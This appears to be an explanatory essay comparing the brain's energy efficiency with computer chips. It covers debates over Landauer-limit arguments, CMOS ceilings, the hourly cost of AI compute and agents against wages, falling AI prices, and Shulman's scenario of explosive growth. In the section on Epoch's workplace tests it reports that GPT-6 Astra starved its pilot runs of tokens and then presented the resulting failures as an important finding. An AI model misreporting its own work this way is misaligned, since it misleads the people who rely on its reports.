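Working machines use more energy than the Landauer limit. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* notes that computers operate far from thermal equilibrium, so their energy use depends on more than the number of bits they erase. Cannell's first concern was reliability, because the random motion of atoms can flip a bit. The chance of this falls as the energy separating the two states rises. By his figures, a switch that uses 0.02 electronvolts, roughly the Landauer minimum, goes wrong 49% of the time. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is 1%, and at 1 electronvolt it is 10^-25. (The simplest formula, e^(−E/kT), gives about 10^-17 at 1 electronvolt and 10^-25 at 1.5.) One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, or 54 times the Landauer limit at body temperature.

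Wiring fills most of the volume of both brains and chips, and Cannell applied the same reasoning to it. He treated a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which receives a bit from its neighbour and erases the one it held before. Each nanometre then takes up to 1 electronvolt per bit, or about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per millimetre for reliable signals and 10 femtojoules with elaborate error correction. Real wires on chips use about this much. The brain's nerve fibres, roughly a million kilometres long in total by his figures, each carry about 10 bits a second, so together they need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

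Synapses need a similar amount of power. Cannell treats a synapse as a device that multiplies an incoming signal by its weight and represents the result as a flow of charged particles. A count of N particles fluctuates by about the square root of N, so telling 256 levels apart (8-bit precision) takes about 65,000 (256^2) particles. He rounds this to 100,000, at somewhat under 0.1 electronvolts each. At 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second, the total is again 0.1 to 1 watt. He takes the brain's power to be 10 watts, so the brain is within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for a device of its size.

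Cannell argues that heat prevents the brain from being smaller, with shorter wires. He calculated that 10 watts leaving a surface of 0.01 square metres is as intense as sunlight on the ground, and would boil the blood without active cooling. A brain a tenth as wide with the same power would reach nearly 1,200 kelvin. However, his figure for the surface area looks too small. A sphere with the volume of a brain has a surface of about 0.06 square metres, and at 20 watts it would settle near freezing point if it lost heat only by radiation and absorbed none from its surroundings.

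Running faster also takes more energy. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a computer's clock. A brain-like machine that ran a thousand times faster would need 10 kilowatts, and one that ran a million times faster would need 10 megawatts. With a fixed 10 watts, a designer must choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Cannell argues that a large memory is more useful to an animal that learns throughout its life.

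Cannell estimated that a 2021 GPU used about 100 watts for switching that ideal single-electron transistors could do with 1 watt. With the wires included, he put the GPU closer to a factor of ten from its practical limit. Its main problem was memory. Reading 10^15 bits of weights from chips 3 centimetres away takes 3 kilojoules, or 300 kilowatts if done 100 times a second. The brain sends only its neurons' outputs over such distances, and these are about 10,000 times fewer than its weights. Cannell estimated that sharing one set of weights among a thousand AI agents on a thousand GPUs would cut the power to about 1 kilowatt per agent, which is 100 times his figure for the brain.

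### What the critics said about switches and synapses

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter carry each spike across a synapse, and that thousands of ions then flow through the cell's membrane and the cell has to pump them back. He could not see how such a process could be within a factor of a thousand of the thermodynamic limit. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a weight and adjusts it during learning, and that a digital circuit doing all this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. Yudkowsky answered that this did not explain why the task needed so many particles.

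DaemonicSigil disputed the physics of both steps. The energy that keeps a bit stable does not have to become heat when the bit is erased, because a suitable device can recover most of it. DaemonicSigil later calculated that even very reliable erasure needs only an energy on the order of kT, about a fiftieth of what Cannell required. No physical law requires a machine to multiply with a noisy flow of particles, either. Sixteen erasures at 0.02 electronvolts each total 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's synapse.

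Cannell responded that brains and ordinary chips recover none of this energy, and that nobody knows how to build a practical multiplier that gets anywhere near 0.32 electronvolts. That may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering rather than physical limits. When pressed, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" instead of thermodynamic limits.

Another commenter argued that the brain might be inefficient even if every synaptic operation used the least energy possible, because a better design might think the same thoughts with far fewer operations. Cannell treated that as a question about software, and pointed out that people rate GPUs by their operations per second without asking how well programs use them. This is a reasonable way to rate hardware, but it leaves open how much energy a better-designed mind would need.

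John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected to Cannell's use of the formula for a body radiating into empty space, because brains lose heat to blood and chips lose it to a heatsink. He calculated that shrinking a device might not raise its temperature, since shorter wires use less power, though he was unsure of part of his formula. Cannell replied that he had meant the radiating temperature only as a starting point, and that the energy used by synapses does not fall when the brain shrinks. Both agreed that engineers can cool a machine much more strongly than blood cools a brain, so even if heat helps explain the brain's size, it does not put the same limit on computers.

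### The energy in a wire

The longest argument was about wires, because Cannell's estimates for both brains and GPUs depend on them. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles, each copying a bit from its neighbour. A wire on a chip behaves as a single conductor, and when a transistor changes the voltage at one end, the rest of the wire follows almost at once. No bit is copied along the way, so Landauer's principle doesn't apply to each nanometre of wire.

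In the standard account, a wire and the metal around it store charge, and changing the wire's voltage by V dissipates about ½CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.3 millivolts would stand out clearly from the noise in a wire. Chips run their wires at the transistor's voltage, so they dissipate about three million times more energy in them than necessary.

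Cannell asked why his formula matched real wires if it was wrong, and Byrnes thought the match was a coincidence. At 500 millivolts, ½CV² gives 1.2 femtojoules per millimetre with a round figure for the capacitance. Real wires have at least ten times that capacitance, which brings the result into the observed range. Cannell also predicted that no ordinary wire at room temperature could use less than about 2 femtojoules per millimetre.

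A commenter called spxtr then did the calculation for a real product, a rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long. With 1 watt of signal going in, the cable loses about 0.9 watts as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces the calculation, and the table compares the result with the other figures.

| Wire | Femtojoules to send one bit one millimetre |
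|---|---|
| Cannell's minimum for reliable signals | 100 |
| Typical wires on chips | 10–100 |
| Cannell's minimum with error correction | 10 |
| Byrnes's estimate at a transistor's voltage | 1.2 |
| spxtr's coaxial cable | 0.06 |
| Byrnes's hypothetical thin cable at 10 millivolts | 0.001 |

The cable is a counterexample to a physical minimum for wires in general, but it is over two centimetres thick, far too large to fit inside a chip. Cannell later regretted the word "fundamental" and said he had meant a trade-off between size and energy in tightly packed devices. He still thought it significant that evolution and human engineers had arrived at similar figures with such different materials. But both use wires to operate switches that need a substantial voltage, which could explain the similarity without invoking tiles.

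Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, ended up much more sceptical of them and judged the tile model "likely invalid". DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil, who had suggested testing the bound on a real cable, each won $150. The prize was for new technical arguments, whether or not they were correct, and the judge called himself a layman. Still, the exchange makes it hard to maintain that thermodynamics puts the brain near a limit. The critics did not show that anyone can build a practical chip with such low-voltage wires, and Byrnes did not claim that anyone can.

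### The ceiling for ordinary transistors

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how efficient chips could become if they still used CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all processors. They added up the minimum energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and supply the current that leaks when transistors are off. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of the best chips at the time.

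The GATE model's ceiling of 3 × 10^14 at 16-bit precision is a sixteenth of this, which is consistent with the energy of an operation growing with the square of the number's length in bits. The same rule gives a ceiling of 1.2 × 10^15 at 8 bits. At 16 bits, the H100 was about 210 times below the ceiling and NVIDIA's Rubin is about 130 times below it, so four years of development have used up little of the room for improvement. At 8 bits, the gap has narrowed from about 420 times to 120. If efficiency at 16 bits grows by 40% a year, chips will reach the ceiling around 2041. If it grows by 12% a year, as it did between the H100 and the Rubin, they will reach it around 2070.

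Cannell expected much less. He cited an estimate that transistors at the end of their development would be only about three times as energy-efficient as those of 2021. NVIDIA's A100, a leading chip that year, was rated at 7.8 × 10^11 FLOP per joule at 16 bits. Per joule, the Rubin already performs 2.8 times as many 16-bit operations as the A100 and about six times as many 8-bit operations. Part of this gain comes from better circuit design, so the estimate could still be right about transistors alone, but it was a poor guide to how much chips could still improve.

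The next table compares the ceiling with a 20-watt brain. It shows which would perform more operations per joule, and by what factor.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Ceiling at 16 bits | Ceiling at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | chip, 60 | chip, 240 |
| 10^15 | chip, 6 | chip, 24 |
| 10^16 | brain, 1.7 | chip, 2.4 |
| 10^17 | brain, 17 | brain, 4 |
| 10^18 | brain, 170 | brain, 40 |

Chips of the present type can therefore overtake the brain only if the brain's work is equivalent to less than about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or 2.4 × 10^16 at 8-bit. These ceilings are for arithmetic alone, so a machine that also has to fetch its weights from distant memory will fall short of them.

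### Ways past the ceiling

Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing information. A reversible machine keeps enough of its intermediate results to run each step backwards, and can then recover the energy in its signals instead of turning it into heat. Michael Frank of Sandia National Laboratories specializes in reversible computing, and Carlsmith interviewed him for Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020).

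Cannell doubts that reversible computing will work at room temperature. In an ordinary chip, each switch removes noise by restoring the signal to a clean 0 or 1 and discarding the error. A reversible chip can't discard anything, so errors build up until it uses energy to correct them. It would also be larger and slower. These difficulties are serious, but Cannell accepts that reversible machines may eventually be more efficient than brains.

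Less radical changes could lower the voltage. In the prize thread, Byrnes described several that he had heard about at a 2013 conference in Berkeley. One was to use microscopic mechanical switches. Thermal noise sets a transistor's minimum voltage because the voltage acts on single electrons. A moving lever can carry 10 or 100 electron charges, so it can respond to a much lower voltage. Another was to keep existing transistors and put a tiny voltage converter in front of each one. Byrnes expected these changes to reduce the energy used in wires by at least one or two orders of magnitude if any of them worked in practice. None was ready in 2013, and he had not followed their progress since.

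Optical links lose almost nothing over distance, but converting a signal to light and back takes about 5 picojoules per bit in an example Cannell cites. The conversion is worthwhile only for links longer than about 5 centimetres, and most wires on a chip are far shorter. Superconducting wires have no resistance but need refrigeration. Cooling by itself does not help much, because although a tenth of the temperature means a tenth of the Landauer limit, the refrigerator uses at least nine times the chip's power to pump out the heat, which cancels the saving.

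Analogue circuits that multiply inside the memory, like IBM's HERMES, would avoid most of the data fetching. Cannell thought they beat digital circuits only below about 8 bits of precision. He expected machines to need brain-like circuits of this kind, and brain-like learning, to run a human-level mind on 10 watts.

### A ceiling or a stage

Cannell cared about these limits because they affect how fast progress could continue after machines match the brain. If hardware could still improve by six orders of magnitude, he expected about two more decades of progress at the rates of the time, which AI could make much faster by improving its own chips. Progress would have to be slower if there were almost no room left for improvement.

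The estimate by Ho and colleagues of the limit for conventional chips falls between the two. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, conventional chips can pass energy parity, but they could then improve only by a further factor of 6 to 24, not a million. If it takes 10^17, parity would require some other kind of hardware. The Landauer limit is too far away to distinguish between these cases.

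A limit on efficiency is also not a limit on ability. One commenter noted that Einstein's brain used no more power than anyone else's, so two minds with equally efficient hardware can differ greatly in what they achieve. Machines can also use more power. Byrnes pointed out that the electricity for an AI server drawing 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less than the minimum wage where he lived, and he expected GPUs to run short long before energy did.

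Cannell largely agreed, except about robots. He added that energy would matter again if there were enough of the machines. At 20 kilowatts each, 250 million of them would use the world's entire energy output, which he put at 5 terawatts.

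## What an hour of AI work costs compared with a wage

A machine can use far more energy than a brain and still cost less per hour than a person's wage, because electricity is so cheap. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the brain's 20 watts would cost 0.2 cents an hour. A machine that draws 1,000 times as much power uses $2 of electricity an hour. The H100, which by Carlsmith's estimate is 35 times less efficient than the brain, uses 7 cents' worth.

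Byrnes first made this point with a larger number. He wrote that nobody would be much bothered if an AGI (an AI that can do all the paid work people do) needed 10,000 times as much power as a brain, because its electricity would still cost less than the Massachusetts minimum wage, then $14.25 an hour. He had used 12 watts for the brain, which gave a total of $12 an hour. A reader pointed out that 10,000 times 20 watts is 200 kilowatts, which costs $18 an hour even at 9 cents a kilowatt-hour, about the lowest price in the United States. Byrnes accepted the correction and changed 10,000 to 1,000. The reader still expected people to build such a machine, but doubted that one costing $60 an hour would change much unless it could do highly skilled work.

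If a brain uses 20 watts and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a machine's electricity bill reaches the wage of $14.25 an hour when it draws about 7,000 times as much power as a brain. Space in a commercial data centre costs more than electricity alone. The reader was recently quoted about 40 cents a kilowatt-hour for it, which would lower the break-even point to about 1,800 times the brain's power.

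### The hourly cost of a chip

The chip itself usually costs much more than its electricity. A simple formula covers both:

hourly cost = purchase price ÷ hours of useful life + power × overhead × electricity price

Useful life here means the hours the chip spends working, and overhead is the data centre's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Take an H100 that costs $30,000, lasts four years, works 60% of the time and sits in a data centre with an overhead of 1.25:

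$30,000 ÷ (35,064 hours × 0.6) = $1.43

0.7 kilowatts × 1.25 × $0.10 = $0.09

The total is $1.52 an hour, and electricity makes up 6% of it. Cutting the chip's power 35-fold, which would bring it to energy parity with the brain on Carlsmith's estimate, would save less than 9 cents an hour. Using the chip 30% of the time instead of 60% would add $1.43 an hour, as would replacing it after two years instead of four.

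The same calculation for NVIDIA's Rubin depends on the chip's price. AI chips cost "tens of thousands of dollars each", according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the table uses three prices. The power figure of 2,500 watts per GPU comes from NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site and already includes the overhead.

| Assumed price of one Rubin | Chip, per hour | Electricity, per hour | Total | Total per 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits |
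|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $1.43 | $0.25 | $1.68 | $0.42 |
| $60,000 | $2.85 | $0.25 | $3.10 | $0.78 |
| $90,000 | $4.28 | $0.25 | $4.53 | $1.13 |

Even at $90,000, the Rubin provides 16-bit arithmetic more cheaply than the $30,000 H100.

Customers who rent chips also pay for the owner's network equipment, buildings, staff and profit. A low rent for an H100 in 2025 was $2 an hour. At that rent, a customer who keeps the chip busy 60% of the time pays $3.33 for each hour of useful work, more than twice what it costs the owner in this example. Scarcity can raise rents further, and Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. If rents doubled to $4, a useful hour would cost $6.67, still less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

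### How many chips make a worker

One way to estimate the cost of an AI worker is to price hardware that matches the brain's computing speed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assumed that each dollar spent on hardware buys 2 × 10^18 FLOP a year. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so the hardware to match one worker would cost about $15,000. That is half the price of the H100 in the example, which has about the same capacity. Spread over four years at 60% use, the $15,000 comes to 71 cents an hour. The hardware would run about 5,300 hours a year, more than twice as many as a full-time employee works.

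The result is proportional to the brain estimate, as the next table shows for the $30,000 H100 and a $60,000 Rubin at 16-bit precision.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | H100s, electricity only | H100s, total | Rubins, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | $0.01 an hour | $0.15 an hour | $0.08 an hour |
| 10^15 | $0.09 | $1.52 | $0.78 |
| 10^16 | $0.88 | $15 | $8 |
| 10^17 | $8.75 | $152 | $78 |
| 10^18 | $88 | $1,520 | $775 |

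If the brain performs 10^16 FLOP/s, it is 350 times as energy-efficient as an H100, but enough H100s to match it cost only $15 an hour. H100s cost less than labour at $50 an hour, the figure Grace used, for any brain estimate below about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At 10^17 FLOP/s, matching the brain with either kind of chip costs more per hour than most people earn. The table also assumes that chips run at peak speed and that software needs no more computation than the brain does.

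Existing AI systems fit this table badly, because the number of chips a model needs per user depends on its size and on how many people share it. The B200 that Chung and colleagues tested handled 512 conversations at once. If that chip costs $3 an hour, each conversation costs 0.6 cents an hour. The 10-trillion-parameter model in NVIDIA's projection takes up 5 terabytes, so it needs 18 Rubin GPUs just to hold its parameters. At $3.10 each, they cost $56 an hour. That is more than many hourly wages if the model serves one person, but only 56 cents per person if it serves a hundred. Epoch AI's highest estimate of how many AI agents could soon exist, nearly 2 billion (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), assumes that they run on cheap models.

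The hourly price users pay for an agent varies just as widely. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on complete physics research projects, lists the average time and cost of a run. Dividing the cost by the time gives an hourly rate.

| Model | Time per run | Cost per run | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 1.73 hours | $26.91 | $15.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.79 hours | $5.33 | $2.98 |
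| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum effort | 1.04 hours | $0.68 | $0.65 |

All three models come from OpenAI. An hour of the most expensive one costs slightly more than the minimum wage in Byrnes's example. Costs also vary widely around the average, with half of Astra's runs costing less than about $15 and one in twenty costing more than $90. An hourly rate is of limited use to an employer because an agent may finish a day's work in an hour or spend it on an approach that fails.

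### Physics calculations for under $3

Comparing what an agent and a person charge for the same finished work is more informative. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. A leading expert in the right area could solve a typical problem in a day or less, and experts in neighbouring areas would need considerably longer. For one problem about black holes, a physicist who had co-written the paper it was based on took about a day to adapt his own calculation. The researchers thought that the few others able to solve it would have needed several days before AI agents existed.

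Five agents attempted the problems. They could search the web and write programs but got no hints. Every answer was a number or set of numbers that was hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for $116.28 in total, or $2.33 per problem attempted. If an expert costs $50 an hour, a day's work costs $400, about 170 times the agent's cost per problem.

That ratio leaves out failures and checking. Suppose that someone checks every answer and, when it is wrong, a person does the calculation from scratch. The expected cost of a correct result is then:

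agent's cost + cost of checking + share of wrong answers × cost of a person doing the work

With half an hour of checking at $50 an hour, the five agents compare as follows.

| Agent | Correct out of 50 | Agent's cost per problem | Expected cost with checking and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | $35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | $62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | $155 |
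| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | $0.75 | $210 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $6.23 | $263 |

All five still cost less than $400, but the order changes. DeepSeek's model costs a third as much as Astra per attempt and six times as much per correct result. Astra's own computing makes up only 7% of its $35, and checking most of the rest.

Half an hour may be too little time to check the work. Some of Opus's errors were subtle. In one case it used starting values from a relevant paper instead of the ones the problem specified. Experts make subtle errors too. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. If the only safe check is to repeat the whole calculation by hand, the agent saves nothing. But a careful employer would then have to pay for the same check on a person's work, which would double the cost of using a person.

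Each agent attempted the set only once, so its score could easily have been a few points higher or lower. Without web access, Astra solved 46 problems and wrongly dismissed two others as impossible. At that success rate, its expected cost would be about $59, still a small fraction of the expert's.

A larger reservation is that the $2.33 covers only work that comes late in ordinary research. An expert had already chosen the problems and put them into a form with a definite answer, and solving them meant extending an existing result with known techniques. Chandra and colleagues report from experience that agents are poor at judging which problems are interesting, and at switching to a related, easier problem when the first proves too hard. If a physicist spends five days finding the right question and one day calculating, an agent that does the calculation at no cost saves only a sixth of the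 physicist's time.

### Work that people have to correct

Epoch AI tested agents on less tidy work by giving them tasks from its own employees' jobs. The first round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The staff graded the results against the standards they expect of one another. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

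A model that scores 65% may save an employee less than 65% of the work, because it may have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take people longest. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Anyone using that report would have to notice the fault, repeat the experiment and rewrite the conclusion. Hong and colleagues write that, on every task, a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

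*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the November round included newer models, but still none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt. The organization now partly automates that step in its daily work.

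Despite these results, a flawed draft can still save money. Suppose an employee paid $50 an hour would take eight hours to do a task, and an agent produces a draft for $27, Astra's average cost in the physics research test. The draft saves money if the employee can find and fix its mistakes in less than about seven and a half hours. If that takes four hours, the job costs $227 instead of $400. Wages make up $200 of that $227, so a free agent would save only another 12%, and the employer gains much more from a model that makes fewer mistakes than from a cheaper one.

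Some jobs also have costs besides labour. METR (2026) has proposed an "expenditure horizon", which measures an AI system's ability in money, using problems that people have already worked hard to optimize. It counts spending on both labour and the computing that experiments need. Where experiments are expensive, an agent whose labour is free could still cost more than the researcher it replaces if it runs twice as many experiments.

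### Why the price falls

The price of AI at a fixed level of ability has fallen rapidly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

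The price in that example fell faster than average because prices fall fastest when an ability is new. They fall about 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of ability can briefly charge extra, until competitors catch up.

Nils H. Lehr, a reader of their article, objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be covering part of the cost. This subsidy could affect the level of prices, but it is a weaker explanation of the trend, because a constant subsidy leaves the rate of decline unchanged. Without technical progress, a 13-fold fall in one year would require companies to go from charging their full costs to covering 92% of them with investors' money, and then to do something similar the next year.

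Cheaper hardware explains the smaller part of the fall. Roodman and Bye estimate that the decline is six times as fast as the decline in the price of computing. Because price declines compound, a 13-fold fall in a year is equivalent to six successive falls by a factor of about 1.5, and hardware accounts for one of them. The other five, which together make a factor of about 8.5 a year, come from other sources, including better training methods, smaller models that do the same work, more efficient software for serving users, and lower profit margins.

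Prices per FLOP probably understate the contribution of hardware. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. By these measures, the same amount of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. If buyers got this improvement at no extra cost, hardware would account for a factor of 2.7 a year and everything else for a factor of 4.8.

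Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year. They looked only at open models, which many companies can offer in competition with one another, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. Other estimates concern the computing needed to train a model to a given level, not the price of using it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts that gain at about sixfold a year, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at between 16-fold and 60-fold for models that catch up with a level others have already reached. The estimates vary too widely to separate the contributions of algorithms and hardware precisely, but all of them are larger than the factor of 1.5 from cheaper arithmetic.

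Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), likewise wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of models' capabilities in recent years. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier despite being trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. This is better evidence than an outsider's guess at a training run, but it concerns what models can do, not what they cost to use. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that also need computing, so some of the progress credited to algorithms depended on having a great deal of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September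 2026.

### The price of a completed task

The prices buyers pay have fallen by much less than 13-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model, tracked from month to month, fell by about 10% a year. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by about 52% a year, or roughly twofold. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models write long chains of reasoning, and their token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

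Zhu's twofold estimate and Roodman and Bye's 13-fold estimate differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model that reaches each score, while Zhu covers the market. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the annual rate by about two-thirds. The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. In the physics test, DeepSeek's agent used 27 times as many tokens as Astra but still cost less per attempt.

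Which trend matters depends on whether the job needs the newest models. A company that always buys the best model may pay as much per task as before and get better work. But reading an invoice doesn't become more demanding each year, so once a cheap model can do it, the employer gets the full benefit of falling prices. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2.

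Human checking does not get cheaper at the same rate. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article called the cost of checking the "price of trust" and expected it to fall much more slowly than the price of passing a benchmark. In the physics example, a 13-fold fall in Astra's price alone would lower the expected cost of a correct calculation from about $35 to $33. Halving the time spent on checking would bring it to about $23. All of these comparisons use present wages, which would change if machines could do most of the work.

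## Shulman's scenario of AI as energy-efficient as the brain

In a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman considered what would happen if machines could do the work of top professionals on 20 watts, the power the brain uses. He expected AI and robots to take over nearly all work, after which the economy could double every few months until it ran out of sunlight or ways to shed heat. He thought it more likely than not that this transition would at least clearly begin within 20 years.

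### The energy budget

About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, while people use something like 10^13 watts. Capturing 5% of the sunlight would give:

2 × 10^17 watts × 0.05 ÷ 8 billion people = 1.25 million watts per person

Capturing 10% would give twice as much. Shulman uses a round million watts, enough for 50,000 brains at 20 watts each or 10,000 robots that use as much power as a human body. He then prices the brains' work at $100 an hour, which millions of Americans earn or exceed. A machine can work all 8,760 hours of the year, so the total is:

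$100 × 8,760 hours × 50,000 = $43.8 billion per person per year

Shulman rounds one machine's yearly earnings up to nearly $1 million and arrives at more than $50 billion.

Without energy parity, the number of workers would be smaller but still large. NVIDIA's Rubin site uses 2,500 watts per GPU, or 625 watts for each 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The table shows how many brain-equivalents a million watts could power.

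| Hardware and brain estimate | Watts per brain-equivalent | Brain-equivalents per person |
|---|---|---|
| As efficient as the brain | 20 | 50,000 |
| Rubin site, 10^15 FLOP/s | 625 | 1,600 |
| Rubin site, 10^16 FLOP/s | 6,250 | 160 |
| Rubin site, 10^17 FLOP/s | 62,500 | 16 |

Even the last row allows for 128 billion AI workers, if someone can write the software and build the power supply. Whether chips can ever match the brain on 20 watts depends on the same brain estimate.

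### Why the labour would not fetch $44 billion

At $44 billion per person, the AI labour available to 8 billion people would be worth about $3.5 × 10^20 a year, roughly three million times the world's present output. Nobody could sell it at that price. Lawyers and engineers earn $100 an hour because they are scarce relative to the work clients want done.

Shulman argues that if energy became a thousand times more plentiful and mental work millions of times more plentiful, an hour of a lawyer's time would become tens of thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast. People would spend more of their income on the things whose supply had grown least, such as housing and services that involve other people. The same thing has already happened with arithmetic. Machines now do billions of times as many sums as the people once employed as "computers" did, but those sums are not worth billions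 of times those people's wages. The $44 billion measures an amount of labour and is a poor guide to anyone's future income.

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes explains why the actual price of AI labour is hard to predict. Economists have found that when a population grows, the extra workers eventually find productive things to do, so wages hold up, and that when demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it and the price falls. AI labour is both a workforce and a manufactured product, so its price depends on whether new uses or new chips arrive faster. Byrnes thinks both would increase rapidly, with the economy growing by much more than 100% a year. He guesses that AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour to run, far below the $1.52 calculated earlier for an H100.

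### Workers from a factory

When a country builds more factories with the same number of workers, each new factory adds less than the last because there are fewer people to run it. The human population grows by only about 1% a year, which limits growth in the rest of the economy. If factories can make the workers too, growth is limited instead by how long the whole system takes to build a copy of itself. Shulman also expects AIs that do research to speed up invention, but this argument doesn't depend on that.

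Shulman's evidence on copying time starts with chips. An H100 costs about $30,000 and has, in his view, about the computing speed of a brain. At $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or 12.5 days. Electricity for those 300 hours costs about $26, so energy parity hardly affects the result. The estimate of the brain's computing speed affects it much more. If matching a worker takes 10^17 FLOP/s, it requires a hundred H100s, which would need 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, to earn back their cost. Wages would also fall as chips multiplied, and at $10 an hour even a single H100 would take four months to earn back its price.

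The 300 hours are a financial payback time, and building a chip factory takes much longer. Shulman partly accounts for this. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover that $100 billion in one year, it would have had to charge about 2.4 times as much. If the whole price of an H100 rose by the same factor, the chip would still pay for itself in a month.

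Shulman responds to the objection that factories take years to build by saying that chip makers expand cautiously, because a slump can bankrupt a company that has overinvested and because new staff need training. He says AI could supply the skills, with people doing the manual work until there were enough robots. This is a good answer about money and staff, but it doesn't establish how fast a factory could be built. He accepts that some steps take a fixed time, such as growing a crystal or waiting for an experiment, but says he has not found one that would stop fast growth.

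Using the whole energy budget would also require enough chips to match 4 × 10^14 brains, at 20 watts each. Starting from Shulman's illustrative figure of 10 million H100s a year, production would have to double about 25 times to reach that number. This would take about two years if production doubled every month, or about 25 years if it doubled every year.

For robots, Shulman cites industrial machines costing $50,000 to $100,000 that could each replace several factory workers with good enough software. For energy, he uses the time a solar panel needs to generate the energy that went into making it. This is already under a year for the leading types, and about eight months for thin panels in equatorial deserts. Rapid expansion lengthens this time because energy must first go into building the panel factory. But the price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to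 about $1, and Shulman thinks another tenfold improvement would allow energy production to double every month.

That last step is doubtful because he cites a fall in the price of panels, while the doubling time depends on the energy needed to make them, which may not fall with the price. A reader of *the industrial explosion*, an essay on the same subject, objected that the energy needed to build a solar-powered factory sets a minimum doubling time, which the essay may have put too low.

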